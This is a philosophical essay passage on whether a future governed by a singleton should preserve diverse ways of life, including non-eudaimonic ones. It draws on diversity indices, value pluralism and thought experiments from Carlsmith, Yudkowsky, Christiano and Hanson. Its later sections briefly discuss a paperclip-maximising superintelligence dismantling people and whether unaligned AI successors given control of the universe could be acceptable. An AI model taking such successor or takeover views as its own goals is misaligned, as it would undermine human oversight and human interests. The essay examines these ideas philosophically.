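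Leibniz faced a similar problem. What he called the mathematical definition of a species puts two things in different species if they differ at all. He believed that no two individuals are exactly alike, so he rejected the definition because it would make every individual its own species. He thought that real species differ in their inner natures, but he admitted that we know very little about these.

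The mathematicians Tom Leinster and Christina Cobbold proposed a more practical solution for ecologists in *Measuring Diversity* (2012). Their method starts with a similarity score for every pair of kinds, from 0 if they have nothing in common to 1 if they are identical. The "ordinariness" of a kind is its average similarity to everything in the population, including itself, with each kind weighted by its share. Diversity is a kind of average of how far from ordinary the members are. One can adjust the formula to give rare kinds more or less weight, and one setting fits the square-root rule exactly:

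*D* = (Σ *pᵢ*/√*oᵢ*)²

Here *pᵢ* is the share of resources that goes to kind *i*, and *oᵢ* is the ordinariness of that kind. If the kinds have nothing in common, each kind's ordinariness equals its share, and the total value under the square-root rule is √(100*D*). To correct the rule for similarity, one can keep this formula and calculate *D* with the true similarity scores.

With *k* equally large kinds, each with similarity *s* to all the others, *D* is *k*/(1 + (*k* − 1)*s*). If the hundred groups with different hats are 99% similar, *D* is 1.01, and the score is 10.05 instead of 100. Adding more hats hardly raises the score, because *D* can never exceed 1/*s*. Four kinds with a similarity of 0.2 count as 2.5 kinds and score 15.8.

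*D* can also fall when an in-between kind is added. Suppose monks and asteroid sorters have a similarity of 0.3 and share the resources equally. *D* is then 1.54. If the singleton adds an order of monks who sort asteroids, with a similarity of 0.7 to each of the others, and divides the resources equally among the three, *D* falls to 1.41 because the population as a whole is more alike. Leibniz, who wanted no gaps in the chain of beings, would have welcomed the new order, so people who value variety can disagree about whether adding a new kind increases it.

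The similarity scores require judgement too. Mining machines and the asteroid sorters might behave almost identically, but only the sorters have experiences. A singleton would treat one as a substitute for the other if it scored kinds by behaviour, but not if it scored them by their inner lives.

### A small place for a non-eudaimonic kind

So far every kind of life has been equally valuable. Suppose instead that there are two kinds, one eudaimonic and one non-eudaimonic because its members, the placid clerks, have no pastimes. The clerks are conscious and don't suffer, but they do nothing for its own sake. A singleton values them a tenth as much as the eudaimonic kind, so *y* units spent on them yield a value of 0.1√*y*.

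The singleton does best when an extra unit would add the same value whichever kind received it. If the eudaimonic kind receives *x* and the clerks receive *y*, that requires 1/(2√*x*) = 0.1/(2√*y*), so *y* must be a hundredth of *x*. Out of 100 units, the clerks get 0.99, and total value rises from 10 to 10.05. In general, the shares are proportional to the squares of the values.

| Value relative to the eudaimonic kind | Share of resources | Total value |
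|---|---|---|
| 1 | 50% | 14.14 |
| 0.5 | 20% | 11.18 |
| 0.1 | 1% | 10.05 |
| 0 | 0% | 10 |

A taste for variety can justify including non-eudaimonic lives without giving them much. How valuable they are relative to eudaimonic lives is a matter of moral opinion. Moorhouse describes a "humanity forever" view, on which futures without recognisably human values might seem empty of what we care about. Someone who held this view strictly might set the relative value at zero.

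The singleton includes the clerks partly because the square root makes the first tiny amount of any new kind very valuable for the resources it uses. A real community of clerks would need some minimum size to survive, and if that were more than about 3.9 units, the singleton would do better to leave the clerks out.

The clerks' 1% share also depends on how quickly returns diminish. If value grew with the 0.9 power of resources instead of the square root, the clerks would get about one part in ten billion. With the steepest diminishing returns that rules of this type allow, their share would approach 9%.

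The number of non-eudaimonic kinds is a more serious complication. A hundred such kinds with nothing in common, each valued at a tenth, would together receive as much as one eudaimonic kind. They would therefore receive half of everything if there were only one eudaimonic kind, and about 4% if there were 25. Nobody knows how many truly different minds without pastimes are possible. If there are vastly more of them than of eudaimonic minds, a singleton that followed the rule could give most of the universe to lives it considered second-rate, unless it judged most of them to be variations of a single kind.

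### New kinds of misery

Hardly anyone would think a world of nothing but torment better if the same amount of torment came in a hundred forms rather than one. Leibniz and Aquinas thought that whatever exists has some goodness in it, so they found it natural that the world should contain as many kinds of things as possible. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Leibniz on the Problem of Evil*, the mature Leibniz held that evil exists only as a local imperfection within some larger good, and that God permits the imperfection while willing the larger good. A world of pure torment would contain no larger good to justify the torment.

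Someone who thinks variety is always good in itself could borrow Moore's distinction between the value a thing has "as a whole" and its value "on the whole", which adds the values of its parts. The variety of the torments might then be a small good that the torments themselves outweigh. But the two worlds contain equal torment, so the varied one would be slightly less bad, which seems wrong. It is more plausible that variety adds no value here.

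The square-root rule fails in a different way if one extends it to suffering. A hundred units of one kind of suffering would count as −10, and a hundred more would bring the total only to −14.1. The second hundred would count less than half as much as the first, so torturing people in the same way would be less bad than causing them equal suffering in different ways. Each victim's pain is just as bad for that victim however many others have felt the same, so a sensible rule has to count suffering in full.

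Variety therefore seems to add value only among things that are already good or at least neutral. Hard lives, such as an ascetic's, can still qualify if they are good overall. A planet with many kinds of crystal might be better than a planet with only one kind, if a world without consciousness can have any value at all. If the placid clerks' days feel slightly bad instead of slightly good, the clerks' share of resources falls from 1% to nothing, however unusual they are.

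## Whether many true values call for many ways of life

Someone who sees no value in variety itself can still want a future with many ways of life, because each may realise a good that the others leave out. If humility and martial glory are both worth having, and nobody can have both, a world of monks is missing something and so is a world of warriors. The argument has three premises and a conclusion:

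1. There are several genuine values, and they do not reduce to one.
2. No single life or culture can fully realise all of them.
3. Other things being equal, a future is better if it realises more of the genuine values.
4. So, other things being equal, a good future contains many ways of life.

### Berlin, Raz and Williams

The first two premises owe most to the philosopher Isaiah Berlin. Crowder (2017) explains in *The Philosophy of History* that Berlin thought goods such as liberty, equality and justice each have a value that can't be expressed in other terms, and that no formula ranks them once and for all. Berlin considered it a conceptual truth that "some among the Great Goods cannot live together". In *A Philosophical Self-Portrait* (Berlin 1996), he wrote that nobody can even conceive of a perfect world that combines truth, justice, mercy, beauty and all the other ultimate values. One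 of his favourite examples came from Machiavelli, who thought that the boldness and love of glory that make a republic strong are incompatible with Christian meekness.

Joseph Raz gave the second premise a more exact form in *The Morality of Freedom* (1986). He calls two ways of life incompatible if, on reasonable assumptions about human nature, one person can't normally exemplify both in a single life. A person can be both an ideal teacher and an ideal parent, but can't have all the virtues of a nun and all those of a mother. Raz doesn't restrict good ways of life to liberal ones. According to *Ethics in the Public Domain*, a London Review of Books review of one of his later books, he denies that a good life requires the kind of individual choice typical of modern liberal cultures.

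The third premise comes from Bernard Williams's introduction to Berlin's *Concepts and Categories* (1978). Williams argues that if there are many genuine values, then the closer a society comes to having only one, the more of them it neglects or suppresses, so "more, to this extent, must mean better." He adds that some values become very pale alongside too many others, and that a person or a society can take only so many seriously. This qualification strengthens the case for separate communities. A secluded monastery, for example, could sustain a vivid form of monastic devotion that might survive only in a pale form in a thoroughly mixed society.

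Williams also attributes to Berlin the idea that it is good to know that values are plural, because it is true. A thousand communities might realise a thousand values and still lack this knowledge, if each were sure that its own value was the only one.

### Mill's experiments in living

John Stuart Mill, a utilitarian, defended different ways of life without assuming value pluralism. In *Pluralism and Liberalism*, Berlin and Williams (1994) mention him as a liberal who was not a pluralist in their sense. The third chapter of his *On Liberty* (1859) gives at least three arguments for different ways of life, and only one of them depends on our ignorance of the best life.

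Mill says that while human beings are imperfect, different experiments in living are useful, just as different opinions are, because people find out what a way of life is worth when somebody tries it. William MacAskill makes a similar case for the far future. Reason's *What We Owe the Future Is Liberalism* reports that he wants a morally exploratory world, with fairly free migration and perhaps charter cities (new cities with their own laws), and that he worries a world government might fix one set of values for an extremely long time. Like Bostrom's practical case for regional diversity, this argument favours communities that others can learn from. It stops applying if people ever learn all they need to know, and it gives no reason to keep a community going once its lessons are recorded.

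Mill also argues that people differ too much for one life to suit everyone. A coat or a pair of shoes fits only if it is made to measure or chosen from a whole warehouse, he says, and lives are harder to fit than coats. This would be true even if everybody knew which life was best for each person. But the argument depends on people being different, and a singleton that could design its citizens could make them similar enough for one life to suit them all.

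Finally, Mill thinks people develop their faculties by choosing how to live, so a person's own way of arranging their life is best because it is their own. This argument doesn't depend on ignorance or on differences between people. But choosing for themselves doesn't guarantee that people will live differently, since a million people could think hard about how to live and all choose the same way of life.

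### Whether there are really several values

Crowder admits he knows of no conclusive proof of value pluralism but considers it a safe bet. People constantly experience conflicts between values, and feel real loss even when they are confident they chose well. In over two thousand years, Western philosophers have found no convincing formula that resolves all such conflicts.

Regret is weaker evidence than it seems. If two friends marry on the same day, a guest who attends one wedding may regret missing the other, even though friendship is the only value involved. Two thousand years of failure is better evidence, but that is a short time compared with how long a singleton's philosophers might have.

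The American philosopher Robert Talisse makes this doubt more precise. He distinguishes metaphysical pluralism, the view that values conflict by their nature, from the epistemic pluralism he defends, the view that we only lack a way to settle certain conflicts at present. If he is right, we have reason to keep several ways of life going for now, but that reason might disappear once the conflicts were resolved. The argument would then become a version of Mill's case for experiments in living.

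### Whether one long life could hold them all

Raz's assumptions about human nature may not hold for uploads or for people who live a million years. Crowder distinguishes conflicts caused by a shortage of time, such as choosing between the library and the cinema, from intrinsic ones, such as the conflict between single and married life. A longer life relieves the shortage of time. It also helps with the choice between married and single life, because someone can be married for one century and single for the next. If there were fifty incompatible ways of life and each took eighty years, one person could live them all in 4,000 years, or 250 times over in a million years.

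Some goods can't be had by living one way and then another. A monk who plans to take up a different life in eighty years has not given his whole life to God. Courage in the face of death requires a real chance of dying. Innocence doesn't return after experience unless the person erases the memory, and someone who erased enough memories might be more like fifty people using one body in turn than one person living fifty lives.

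Williams raised a related difficulty in "The Makropulos Case" (1973), an essay about a fictional woman who has lived for three centuries and is bored with everything. He argued that a person whose character stays the same will eventually run out of things that interest them. If their character changes enough to prevent this, they may have little reason to look forward to a life so unlike anything they now want.

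Even if one person can live many lives in turn, a singleton would still need most of the communities. Someone who spends eighty years as a nun needs a convent. If people live the fifty lives in any order they like, about one person in fifty will be living each of them at any moment, and the world will look as varied as if everyone had stayed in one community. Long lives mainly weaken the case for permanently different *kinds* of people, because ordinary people could sort the asteroids for eighty years at a time, provided they could come to love the work.

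Redesigning minds might go further, by making someone both contemplative and bold. But it wouldn't remove the conflicts that Berlin thought were conceptual. A judge with a redesigned mind still couldn't impose the full penalty that justice requires and also grant the pardon that mercy recommends. Such a conflict doesn't require separate ways of life, though, because the same court can be strict in one case and lenient in another. Williams notes that Berlin was concerned above all with the tension between values in one mind, not with disagreements between societies.

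This leaves the second premise weaker than Berlin's examples suggest. The conflicts most certain to survive any change in human nature are often ones a single society can handle case by case. Many of the conflicts that now call for separate societies depend on how long humans live and how their minds happen to work.

### Comparing futures without a common scale

The third premise is safest when a value can be added without sacrificing any other. In *Liberal Pluralism*, a review of a 2002 book by the American political theorist William Galston, Green points out that one political arrangement can be better than another in some respects and worse in none, even if the values are incommensurable. If convent life realises a genuine value, a future that has everything another has, plus a thriving convent, is better in this way.

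In a finite universe, the convent uses resources that could have gone to something else, so a singleton has to weigh a gain in one value against a loss in another. Berlin and Williams explain that incommensurable values cannot be measured in a common unit, and that no other general procedure, such as always ranking justice above loyalty, settles every conflict between them. They think people can still reason about these conflicts. Loyalty may matter more than justice in one situation and less in another, and reasonable people can discuss which matters more in a given situation and agree. But such judgements depend on the details of a case, so it is unclear how far they extend to a choice between whole futures, each containing countless cases.

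The philosopher Ruth Chang argues that two options can be comparable even though neither is better and they are not equally good. She calls such options "on a par". Suppose a contemplative future and an adventurous one seem to be on a par. If they were equally good, slightly improving the contemplative future would make it better than the adventurous one. It doesn't seem to, so they were not equally good.

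A simple model shows what this does to the argument for many ways of life. Each future below gets a mark out of ten for contemplation and another for adventure. Reasonable people may give contemplation any weight from 30% to 70%, with the rest going to adventure, and one future counts as better only if it scores higher at every permitted weight. (Chang thinks parity is a relation in its own right, not just disagreement about weights, so this is only a rough illustration of her view.)

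| Future | Contemplation | Adventure | Score at 30% weight on contemplation | Score at 70% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Contemplative | 9 | 3 | 4.8 | 7.2 |
| Contemplative, slightly improved | 9.2 | 3 | 4.86 | 7.34 |
| Adventurous | 3 | 9 | 7.2 | 4.8 |
| Thinly mixed | 6 | 6 | 6 | 6 |
| Richly mixed | 7.5 | 7.5 | 7.5 | 7.5 |

The thin mixture has plenty of both values but is no better than either specialised future. The rich mixture is better than all three. So even if pluralism is true, whether a mixed future is better also depends on how much of each value the world loses by making room for the other. If the first convents and expeditions achieve the most, a mixture can be rich. If contemplation is at its best only when a whole civilisation is devoted to it, specialising may be just as reasonable.

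Parity also creates a danger if a singleton can reorganise the world more than once. It could move from the improved contemplative future to the adventurous one, since neither is better, and later move to the original contemplative future for the same reason. Each step would be permissible, but the world would end up worse than it began. To avoid this, the singleton would have to take account of what it had already given up, or commit to a choice. Chang thinks that people can rationally commit to one of two options that are on a par. Different communities could commit to different options, which gives a singleton a reason to let them choose but no reason to ensure that someone chooses each option.

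Larry Temkin raises a more radical doubt in *Rethinking the Good* (2012). He argues that "better than" may not be transitive, so that A can be better than B, and B better than C, without A being better than C. In a series of futures where each has many more people than the last but slightly less good lives, every step may look like an improvement, although the final future looks worse than the first. Similarly, a singleton could close one small community at a time, each time for a large gain in wellbeing, until only one way of life is left. If Temkin is right, the whole process might be a loss even though every step is an improvement. Many philosophers find it easier to believe that at least one of the judgements in such a series is mistaken.

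Two further doubts about the third premise don't depend on rankings. First, the right response to some values is to respect them, not to multiply them. A person who values honesty, for example, tells the truth but needn't found a town of honest people. Second, Raz argued in his Tanner lectures that some values exist only because people have developed practices that sustain them. Excellence at chess, for instance, didn't exist before chess did. If new practices bring new values into existence, the premise implies that every worthwhile game nobody invents makes a future worse, and hardly anyone would regard that as a loss.

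### Whether anyone must sustain the diversity

Even if a varied future would be better, a singleton might have no duty to bring it about. The debate on this point is mostly about liberal states and whether value pluralism supports liberalism. Ye (2016), in *To Infer Liberalism from Value Pluralism*, sets out Talisse's objections. Talisse holds that pluralism describes values and that no description entails what anyone ought to do, so those who derive liberalism from pluralism must have assumed liberal ideas at the start. He adds that liberals typically rank some value, such as liberty, above the rest, which pluralism rules out.

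Richard Arneson reaches a similar verdict in *Value pluralism does not support liberalism*, which denies that pluralism creates any presumption in favour of liberty. Ye reports his point that a Stalinist regime could accept that values are plural and conclude that this makes freedom too dangerous.

Ye replies with the example of a child drowning in a pond. A passer-by could walk on without contradiction, but a sensible person still concludes that they ought to help, because practical reasoning draws on ends that people already have. This is a reasonable answer to the complaint about descriptions. In any case, the argument for many ways of life doesn't rest on description alone, since its third premise is a claim about what makes a future better. The harder question is whether anyone must make sacrifices to improve the future in that way.

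In 1994 George Crowder argued that pluralism undermined the case for liberalism. Berlin and Williams replied that pluralists need only make a stronger case for some value connected with liberalism than its enemies can make for a rival value. Crowder later changed his mind, and in *The Problem of Value Pluralism* he argues that the idea of pluralism itself yields norms of value diversity, personal autonomy and inclusive democracy. He gives diversity of values priority over diversity of cultures, so having two communities with different languages and rituals but the same values would add little diversity of the kind he values most.

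Galston would give groups more freedom. In *The Practice of Liberal Pluralism*, he defends "expressive liberty", which extends the free exercise of religion to comprehensive views of human life that aren't religious. Groups needn't be liberal inside, but their members must have a real chance to leave, and the state would still forbid some practices, such as human sacrifice. Green objects that the case for this toleration depends little on pluralism. Galston's state counts as tolerating a practice if it doesn't use force to forbid it, and most plausible theories of value support a presumption in favour of that much. Real groups usually want more, including protection and public money.

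John Gray, a British political philosopher, thinks pluralism threatens liberalism. According to *Value Pluralism, Autonomy and Toleration*, Galston moves from pluralism to a liberalism based on toleration, while Gray rejects liberalism outright because it favours one set of values. Gray proposes a *modus vivendi*, terms of peaceful coexistence between ways of life that share institutions but not values. Some of those ways of life may be illiberal. Alex Zakaras's *Reply to Galston and Crowder* (2013) also finds nothing incoherent in a pluralist defence of illiberal institutions.

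Galston replies to Gray, rightly in Green's view, that pluralism can justify people in choosing a narrow life for themselves, but not in forcing others into it or stopping those who have lost their faith from leaving. The disagreement would matter a great deal under a singleton. If some valuable ways of life survive only because nobody can leave them, Galston's rule would end them, and Gray could fairly call that a loss of genuine value. But he would still have to explain why people should be kept in those ways of life to preserve it.

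Neither *modus vivendi* nor expressive liberty requires a singleton to rescue a way of life that its members are peacefully abandoning. Crowder's norm of value diversity might require this, but only if no other community realised the same values.

### Which non-eudaimonic goals the argument protects

The argument covers ways of life that realise some genuine value, regardless of who likes them, which separates it from relativism. In his Tanner lectures, Raz accepts value pluralism but rejects social relativism, the view that the merit of an action or anything else depends on the society in question. A relativist could say that sorting asteroids is good by the sorters' standards and claim nothing more. But if the last sorter lost interest, no one would hold those standards, and a relativist would have trouble saying what the world had lost. A pluralist could say that it had lost something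 valuable, or that the sorters had been wrong all along.

A non-eudaimonic way of life therefore adds something to the world only if it realises a value that other ways of life don't, or realises one to a higher degree. Bostrom's joyless workers may show endurance and skill, but so do mountaineers and watchmakers, who also enjoy themselves. The non-sentient machines might meet this condition if intricate order is valuable without anyone to appreciate it, which many pluralists would deny.

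The asteroid sorters have a better case. Their purpose probably falls within what Berlin called the "human horizon", the range of purposes that people can understand from the inside even when they don't share them. A shell collector, for example, can probably understand the sorters well. But being understandable isn't enough. In Crowder's example, human sacrifice falls within the horizon but arguably outside the narrower core of values that all or most societies endorse.

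The argument is of almost no help in thinking about minds whose purposes no human could understand. Williams describes the plurality of values as a truth about human nature, revealed through history, and that history is only of human beings. Such minds might realise values that we can't recognise, or none at all, and we can't work out which from the evidence for Berlin's pluralism.

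## Thought experiments about beings with alien or joyless goals

People mostly invent cases to work out what a very different mind would be worth, because we can't learn this from the history of human values. The most useful cases change one feature, such as whether anyone is conscious, and leave everything else alone. They also separate two decisions that a singleton would face at different times: how to treat a strange being that already exists, and whether to create more like it.

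### A world with nobody in it

In *Principia Ethica*, Moore asked readers to imagine the most beautiful world they could, with mountains, rivers, sunsets and stars, and then the ugliest, a single heap of filth. He asked them to suppose that nobody had ever seen or ever could see either world. Moore thought it better that the beautiful one exist. He was arguing against Henry Sidgwick, who thought nobody could reasonably aim at beauty that no one would ever contemplate. In *Ethics* (1912), Moore held instead that nothing is good in itself unless it contains some consciousness.

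Bostrom describes a society of mindless modules that would be much busier than Moore's unseen world. He thinks all its wealth and technology would still be worthless, because there would be "nobody there to benefit from it". This reason shows only that nothing in that society would be good *for* anyone. Moore was asking whether something can be good without being good for anyone, and Bostrom gives no argument that it can't.

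Moore's example is flawed because it is hard to think of an unseen sunset without picturing it. It may help to suppose that one person could make the unseen world beautiful by putting up with toothache for a year. I suspect few people would ask that of anyone, even if they preferred the beautiful world when no one had to suffer for it.

Moore's earlier view is compatible with this, since he gave unseen beauty little value. On that view, a singleton might prefer a galaxy of intricate, unconscious machinery to one of bare rock, but it would have hardly any reason to choose the machinery over a galaxy where people could live.

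### Whether an agent without experience can be wronged

Unlike mountains, Bostrom's modules could pursue goals and make plans, and might ask not to be shut down. Some philosophers think this matters even if the modules feel nothing. Shelly Kagan, in *How to Count Animals* (2019), is inclined to think that an agent can count morally without being sentient.

One argument for this view starts from theories on which a person's life goes well to the extent that they get what they want. A woman might want a faithful husband but have one who deceives her all her life. Many people think her life goes worse for it, even though she never feels the difference. If a frustrated desire can harm someone without affecting her experience, perhaps it can also harm an agent that has no experiences.

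That last step is large, because the wife is a conscious person who cares about her marriage, even if she never discovers the deceit. A thermostat also has something like a goal, but nobody feels sorry for it when the room stays too cold. Bostrom expects that most people would value an alien structure as complex as a human brain only if they thought it could have conscious experiences.

David Chalmers takes a middle position in *Reality+* (2022). He thinks consciousness is necessary for moral standing, but pleasure and pain are not. He imagines an extreme kind of Vulcan, named after the unemotional people in *Star Trek*, who is conscious but never feels happy or unhappy. Chalmers thinks it would still be seriously wrong to kill one for a trivial gain. If he is right, the placid clerks have a claim to go on living that doesn't depend on whether they feel pleasure or pain.

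In *Being nicer than Clippy* (2024), the philosopher Joe Carlsmith describes himself as unusually open to tolerating and respecting agents that aren't conscious. He imagines aliens who examine us and conclude that we aren't "schmonscious", because our introspection lacks some mechanism that theirs has. They could be as sure that schmonsciousness is what matters as we are that consciousness is. We would want them to hesitate before denying us basic rights, so perhaps we should hesitate before denying such rights to agents that aren't conscious. Carlsmith also doubts that our present concept of consciousness is clear enough to carry so much moral weight, and he would rather include too many beings than too few.

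He adds that norms of tolerance and respect for boundaries developed partly because they help agents with different aims cooperate, and they can do this whether or not the other party is conscious. This is a good reason to honour agreements with unconscious robots, but it doesn't show that anyone could wrong them. People also keep contracts with companies, but feel no remorse about closing a company down.

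The schmonscious aliens present a more serious challenge because they cast doubt on using consciousness to decide who counts, though they don't show that agency should replace it. Some boundary is necessary to exclude thermostats and talking toys. Carlsmith's best guess combines agency, cognitive sophistication and whether the being would have been a good partner for cooperation in other circumstances, but he admits that it needs much more work.

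### Two tests from a science-fiction story

Conscious beings with alien goals have feelings that clearly matter morally, but their goals may be dreadful. In Yudkowsky's 2009 novella *Three Worlds Collide*, a human spaceship meets two such species. He wrote it to illustrate some points about naturalistic metaethics, which tries to explain morality as part of the natural world.

The first species, introduced in *The Baby-Eating Aliens*, are crystalline creatures whom the humans call Babyeaters. A parent may have a hundred children, and the adults eat all but one. The children are old enough to talk, and they protest and scream. Long ago, the tribes couldn't feed all their young, so they culled them and punished any parent who showed mercy. The Babyeaters later gained the technology to have only one child each but chose not to use it. By then the sacrifice had become the centre of their morality,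 and their word for "good" means "to eat children".

The Babyeaters love their children, tell stories, value friendship and no longer fight wars among themselves. They are neither sadistic nor joyless, and they easily count as eudaimonic by Bostrom's definition, so that definition can't explain what is wrong with their way of life. The obvious explanation is the harm to the children. If one child in a hundred survives, 99% of all Babyeaters ever born have been eaten as children, so asking only the adults whether they are content would leave out almost everyone.

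The humans can't simply argue the Babyeaters out of eating their children. The ship's expert on alien psychology warns that the Babyeaters have no concept of forgiveness, so if they came to believe they had done something so wrong, they would hunt themselves to extinction. The humans also couldn't save the children and leave the adults' morality intact.

A reader of *Three Worlds Decide*, the fifth part of the story, asked why humans should care what the Babyeaters do, since nobody wants to make lions eat vegetables. Unlike lions, the Babyeaters understand what they are doing and could stop. That makes them more blameworthy, but a zebra's pain is just as bad whether or not the lion had a choice. Someone who would intervene only to prevent suffering should probably worry about lions too. The Babyeaters' children can also understand what is about to happen and ask for it to stop, which is a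 further reason to help them.

The second species, the Super Happy People, want to eliminate suffering by fundamentally altering human minds. They view human parents, who let their children grow up with pain, much as the humans view the Babyeaters. In *Three Worlds Decide* they propose a compromise that would change all three species. Yudkowsky wrote two endings. Humanity undergoes the change in one, and in the other the crew destroy an inhabited star system, killing a great many people, to stop the Super Happy People from reaching the rest of humanity.

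A fan analysis on All The Tropes points out that the Super Happy People have friends, create new things and make discoveries, so they are more than pleasure addicts. If so, a singleton might welcome more of them. The objection is that they would change existing people against their will.

Anyone who would stop the Babyeaters but resist the Super Happy People needs a reason other than a preference for human values, since each species could equally appeal to its own. Consent is a better reason, because the Babyeaters' children beg to be spared, while many human adults would refuse to give up grief even if they could also be rid of physical pain. But individuals differ in what they consent to, and some people in severe pain would immediately accept the Super Happy People's offer to end suffering. If humanity refused on everyone's behalf, it would be keeping these people in pain for the sake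 of other people's idea of a good life.

### How much of human value a good future needs

In "Value is Fragile", an essay from the same year, Yudkowsky argued much more pessimistically that a future would contain almost nothing of worth unless the goals that shaped it were inherited in detail from human morality. Getting most of the goals right would not be enough, just as dialling most of a phone number correctly doesn't connect you to the right person. If the minds in charge had every human value except a dislike of boredom, they might repeat one excellent experience for ever, and if they lacked only a concern for conscious experience, they might build a brilliant civilisation that contained no conscious beings.

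In an essay on C. S. Lewis, Carlsmith simplifies this reasoning to two premises. The first is that intense optimisation for slightly wrong goals soon destroys nearly all value, and the second is that the future will consist of intense optimisation for some set of goals.

Both premises are open to question. The futures in Yudkowsky's examples lack something crucial, but a future that lacked only the human love of dancing would not be worthless. And even if whoever controls the whole universe must have almost exactly the right goals, it doesn't follow that everyone living in it must. Asteroid sorters, for example, can't optimise a galaxy if they are confined to one belt. The fragility argument therefore gives strong reason to design a singleton carefully, but only weak reason to exclude minorities with odd goals.

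The usual illustration of a wrong goal is the paperclip maximiser, or "Clippy", an imaginary superintelligence that wants only to make as many paperclips as possible and would take people apart for their atoms. In *Cosmopolitan value*, an article about the limits of sympathy for such beings, a speaker answers the objection that refusing to sympathise with Clippy is prejudice. The speaker would happily accept a civilisation of non-organic beings who appreciated their daily lives in ways we wouldn't understand, but argues that a paperclip maximiser would not create one, and that anyone who really understood what it did with the universe would be horrified.

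Nate Soares, a colleague of Yudkowsky's, argues that the wish to see alien minds flourish is itself a human value. In one of his parables, friendly humans meet the drones of an ant queen and expect to be welcomed as fellow minds. The drones would rather kill them for their resources, and trade only because the humans are too strong to kill. In another, a runaway AI fills the universe with puppet shows that nobody watches. The result seems bleak even though no two shows are alike.

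Soares's argument doesn't give humans a reason to abandon this value, because a value with human origins can still be worth acting on. But it means that a singleton run by very different minds might have no interest in diversity. Paul Christiano, another AI researcher, is less pessimistic. He argues that people care at least a little about what weaker creatures want, and that we have no good reason to be sure other minds would care so much less. Neither has much evidence, since humans are the only example we have. Even a kind singleton might not preserve diversity, since the Super Happy People are kind in their way.

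### Paperclip lovers who keep the peace

Carlsmith thinks the contest between humans and Clippy makes it too easy to forget that they differ in more than how they want matter to be used. A classical utilitarian with enough power might also take people apart to make room for hedonium. But most people think they should be nice to others, and Carlsmith takes niceness to include giving some weight to what others want just because they want it. He doesn't think this is all there is to ethics, because it would also give weight to what sadists want.

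Carlsmith imagines a sect of humans who love paperclips. It has been growing since the 1960s, and its members are kind and law-abiding. They spend their spare money on paperclips, which they stack in their yards and garages. Their neighbours may find this strange, as they may find some people's taste in music strange, but a liberal society would leave the sect alone. Carlsmith calls the wish to control what other people do with what is properly theirs a "meddling preference".

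He extends the same tolerance to a civilisation of peaceful aliens who spend everything on paperclips, with no suffering and very little happiness. He thinks a human who woke up there with the power to take over should mostly leave the aliens alone, even if the human cared much more about fun than about paperclips. He would stop tolerating the aliens if they tortured anyone, even on their own property.

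Suppose the human sect is more productive than everyone else and slowly comes to own most of the world by fair and lawful means. Nobody loses their home, and the others still have ample room, but most of the galaxies will become paperclips. Carlsmith calls this a "catastrophic waste of potential". He also insists that it is very different from conquest and that the others would not be justified in treating it as an invasion. They could compete for unclaimed space but should not become aggressors to get it.

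Bostrom would use taxes to prevent this slow loss of ground. Carlsmith wonders whether one could tax rich paperclip lovers to help poor staple lovers, but leaves the question open. He concedes that a future might respect every basic liberal norm and still lose love, joy and even consciousness. Some people would therefore have to care about those things and have enough power to preserve them.

The example may support less tolerance than it seems to. The members of the sect are human, so readers probably assume that they also have friends and enjoy their dinners. They stop at the fence, whereas a strict maximiser would respect it only as long as this led to more paperclips. The comparison with noise musicians and stamp collectors works for beings who like paperclips a great deal, but it works for Clippy itself only if something permanently prevents Clippy from taking what lies beyond the fence.

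### Successors and descendants with other values

In *When is unaligned AI morally valuable?* (2018), Christiano considers AI systems that don't share our preferences but flourish on their own terms. He calls such a system a good successor if it would be reasonable to build it and give it control of the universe. Christiano thinks comparing these systems to corporations is just as accurate as comparing them to our children, which leads many people to feel we should be happy for them whatever they do. We can imagine them spreading through space and making strange art, or equally as an automated soft-drinks company expanding in pursuit of something like profit. He concludes that we can't assume an unaligned system would be a good successor, but leaves open that some would be.

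Hanson is more willing to accept successors with other values, and Carlsmith sets out Hanson's case in *Does AI risk "other" the AIs?*. Hanson thinks AIs would resemble us more than many people fear, because their makers would design them for roles in a human economy, and because laws and social incentives would restrain them. He also expects future humans to differ from us more than most people assume. Human values have already changed enormously, mainly through competition, chance and new technology, and only a little through rational reflection. He argues that if we accept such change in our descendants, fearing AIs much more is partiality towards our own group.

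Carlsmith thinks the first half of this case needs more argument, because fitting into the economy doesn't guarantee humanlike values, and laws that protect humans may not hold if AIs have most of the power. He takes the second half more seriously.

Hanson asks whether we aren't glad that the ancient Greeks failed to make us more like them. Carlsmith replies that nearly everyone is glad to have the values they have. If we created beings who wanted to maximise suffering, they would be glad to have theirs too. A better question is whether the Greeks themselves, after reflection, would be glad they failed. If someone could have convinced Aristotle that slavery was wrong, by his own standards he should welcome its abolition. But Hanson doesn't think reason drove most of the change in values. If our descendants' values would horrify us even once we fully understood them, it is hard to see why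 we should accept them.

Carlsmith nonetheless shares some of Hanson's discomfort with controlling future people's values. He uses a thought experiment to distinguish such control from brainwashing. A boulder is rolling towards a button that will create Sally, who cares only about paperclips. Someone diverts it to another button, which creates Bill, who cares about moral duties. Nobody has brainwashed Sally, because she never existed.

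That answers a complaint on Sally's behalf, but Bill might have one too. Carlsmith's essay on Lewis discusses Lewis's fear that one generation would learn to decide the values of all later ones. Lewis compared good teachers to grown birds teaching young birds to fly, and the powerful generation to poultry-keepers, who shape their birds for purposes the birds know nothing about. Bostrom's colonists with a built-in desire to obey might well wonder whether they are more like the young birds or the poultry.

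### What each kind of life is owed

The three kinds of non-eudaimonic life come out quite differently once we separate the treatment of existing beings from the creation of new ones.

| Kind of life | If it already exists | Reason to create more |
|---|---|---|
| Agents without consciousness | Keep agreements with them, and be cautious if they might have moral standing | None for their own sake, and at most a slight one for beauty or order |
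| Conscious, joyless workers | Protect them, and offer relief or different work | None if their lives are neutral, and a reason against if their lives are bad |
| Contented beings with alien goals | Leave them free unless they harm others | Their happiness counts in favour, but other good lives may need the same resources |

Under these rules, a singleton could let the joyless workers disappear as a kind, because nobody would have grounds for complaint once the last of them had changed or died. Some might refuse the offer of another life, and killing them out of pity would be wrong.

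The asteroid sorters are harder to treat in this way, because they might want children who share their passion. Respecting the sorters then includes letting them have such children, within the limits that apply to everyone, but it doesn't include giving them a right to another asteroid belt. Their way of life might therefore last because they want it to, even if the singleton saw no value in preserving their kind.

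Satisfying a preference someone already has matters more than creating a new preference in order to satisfy it. If every satisfied preference made the world better, an easy way to improve it would be to create endless minds that each wanted one paperclip and had it. Carlsmith mentions possible people as one of the problems for a morality based only on preferences. A person could consistently refuse both to take a paperclip from one of these minds and to create another such mind.

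### How far to trust the verdicts

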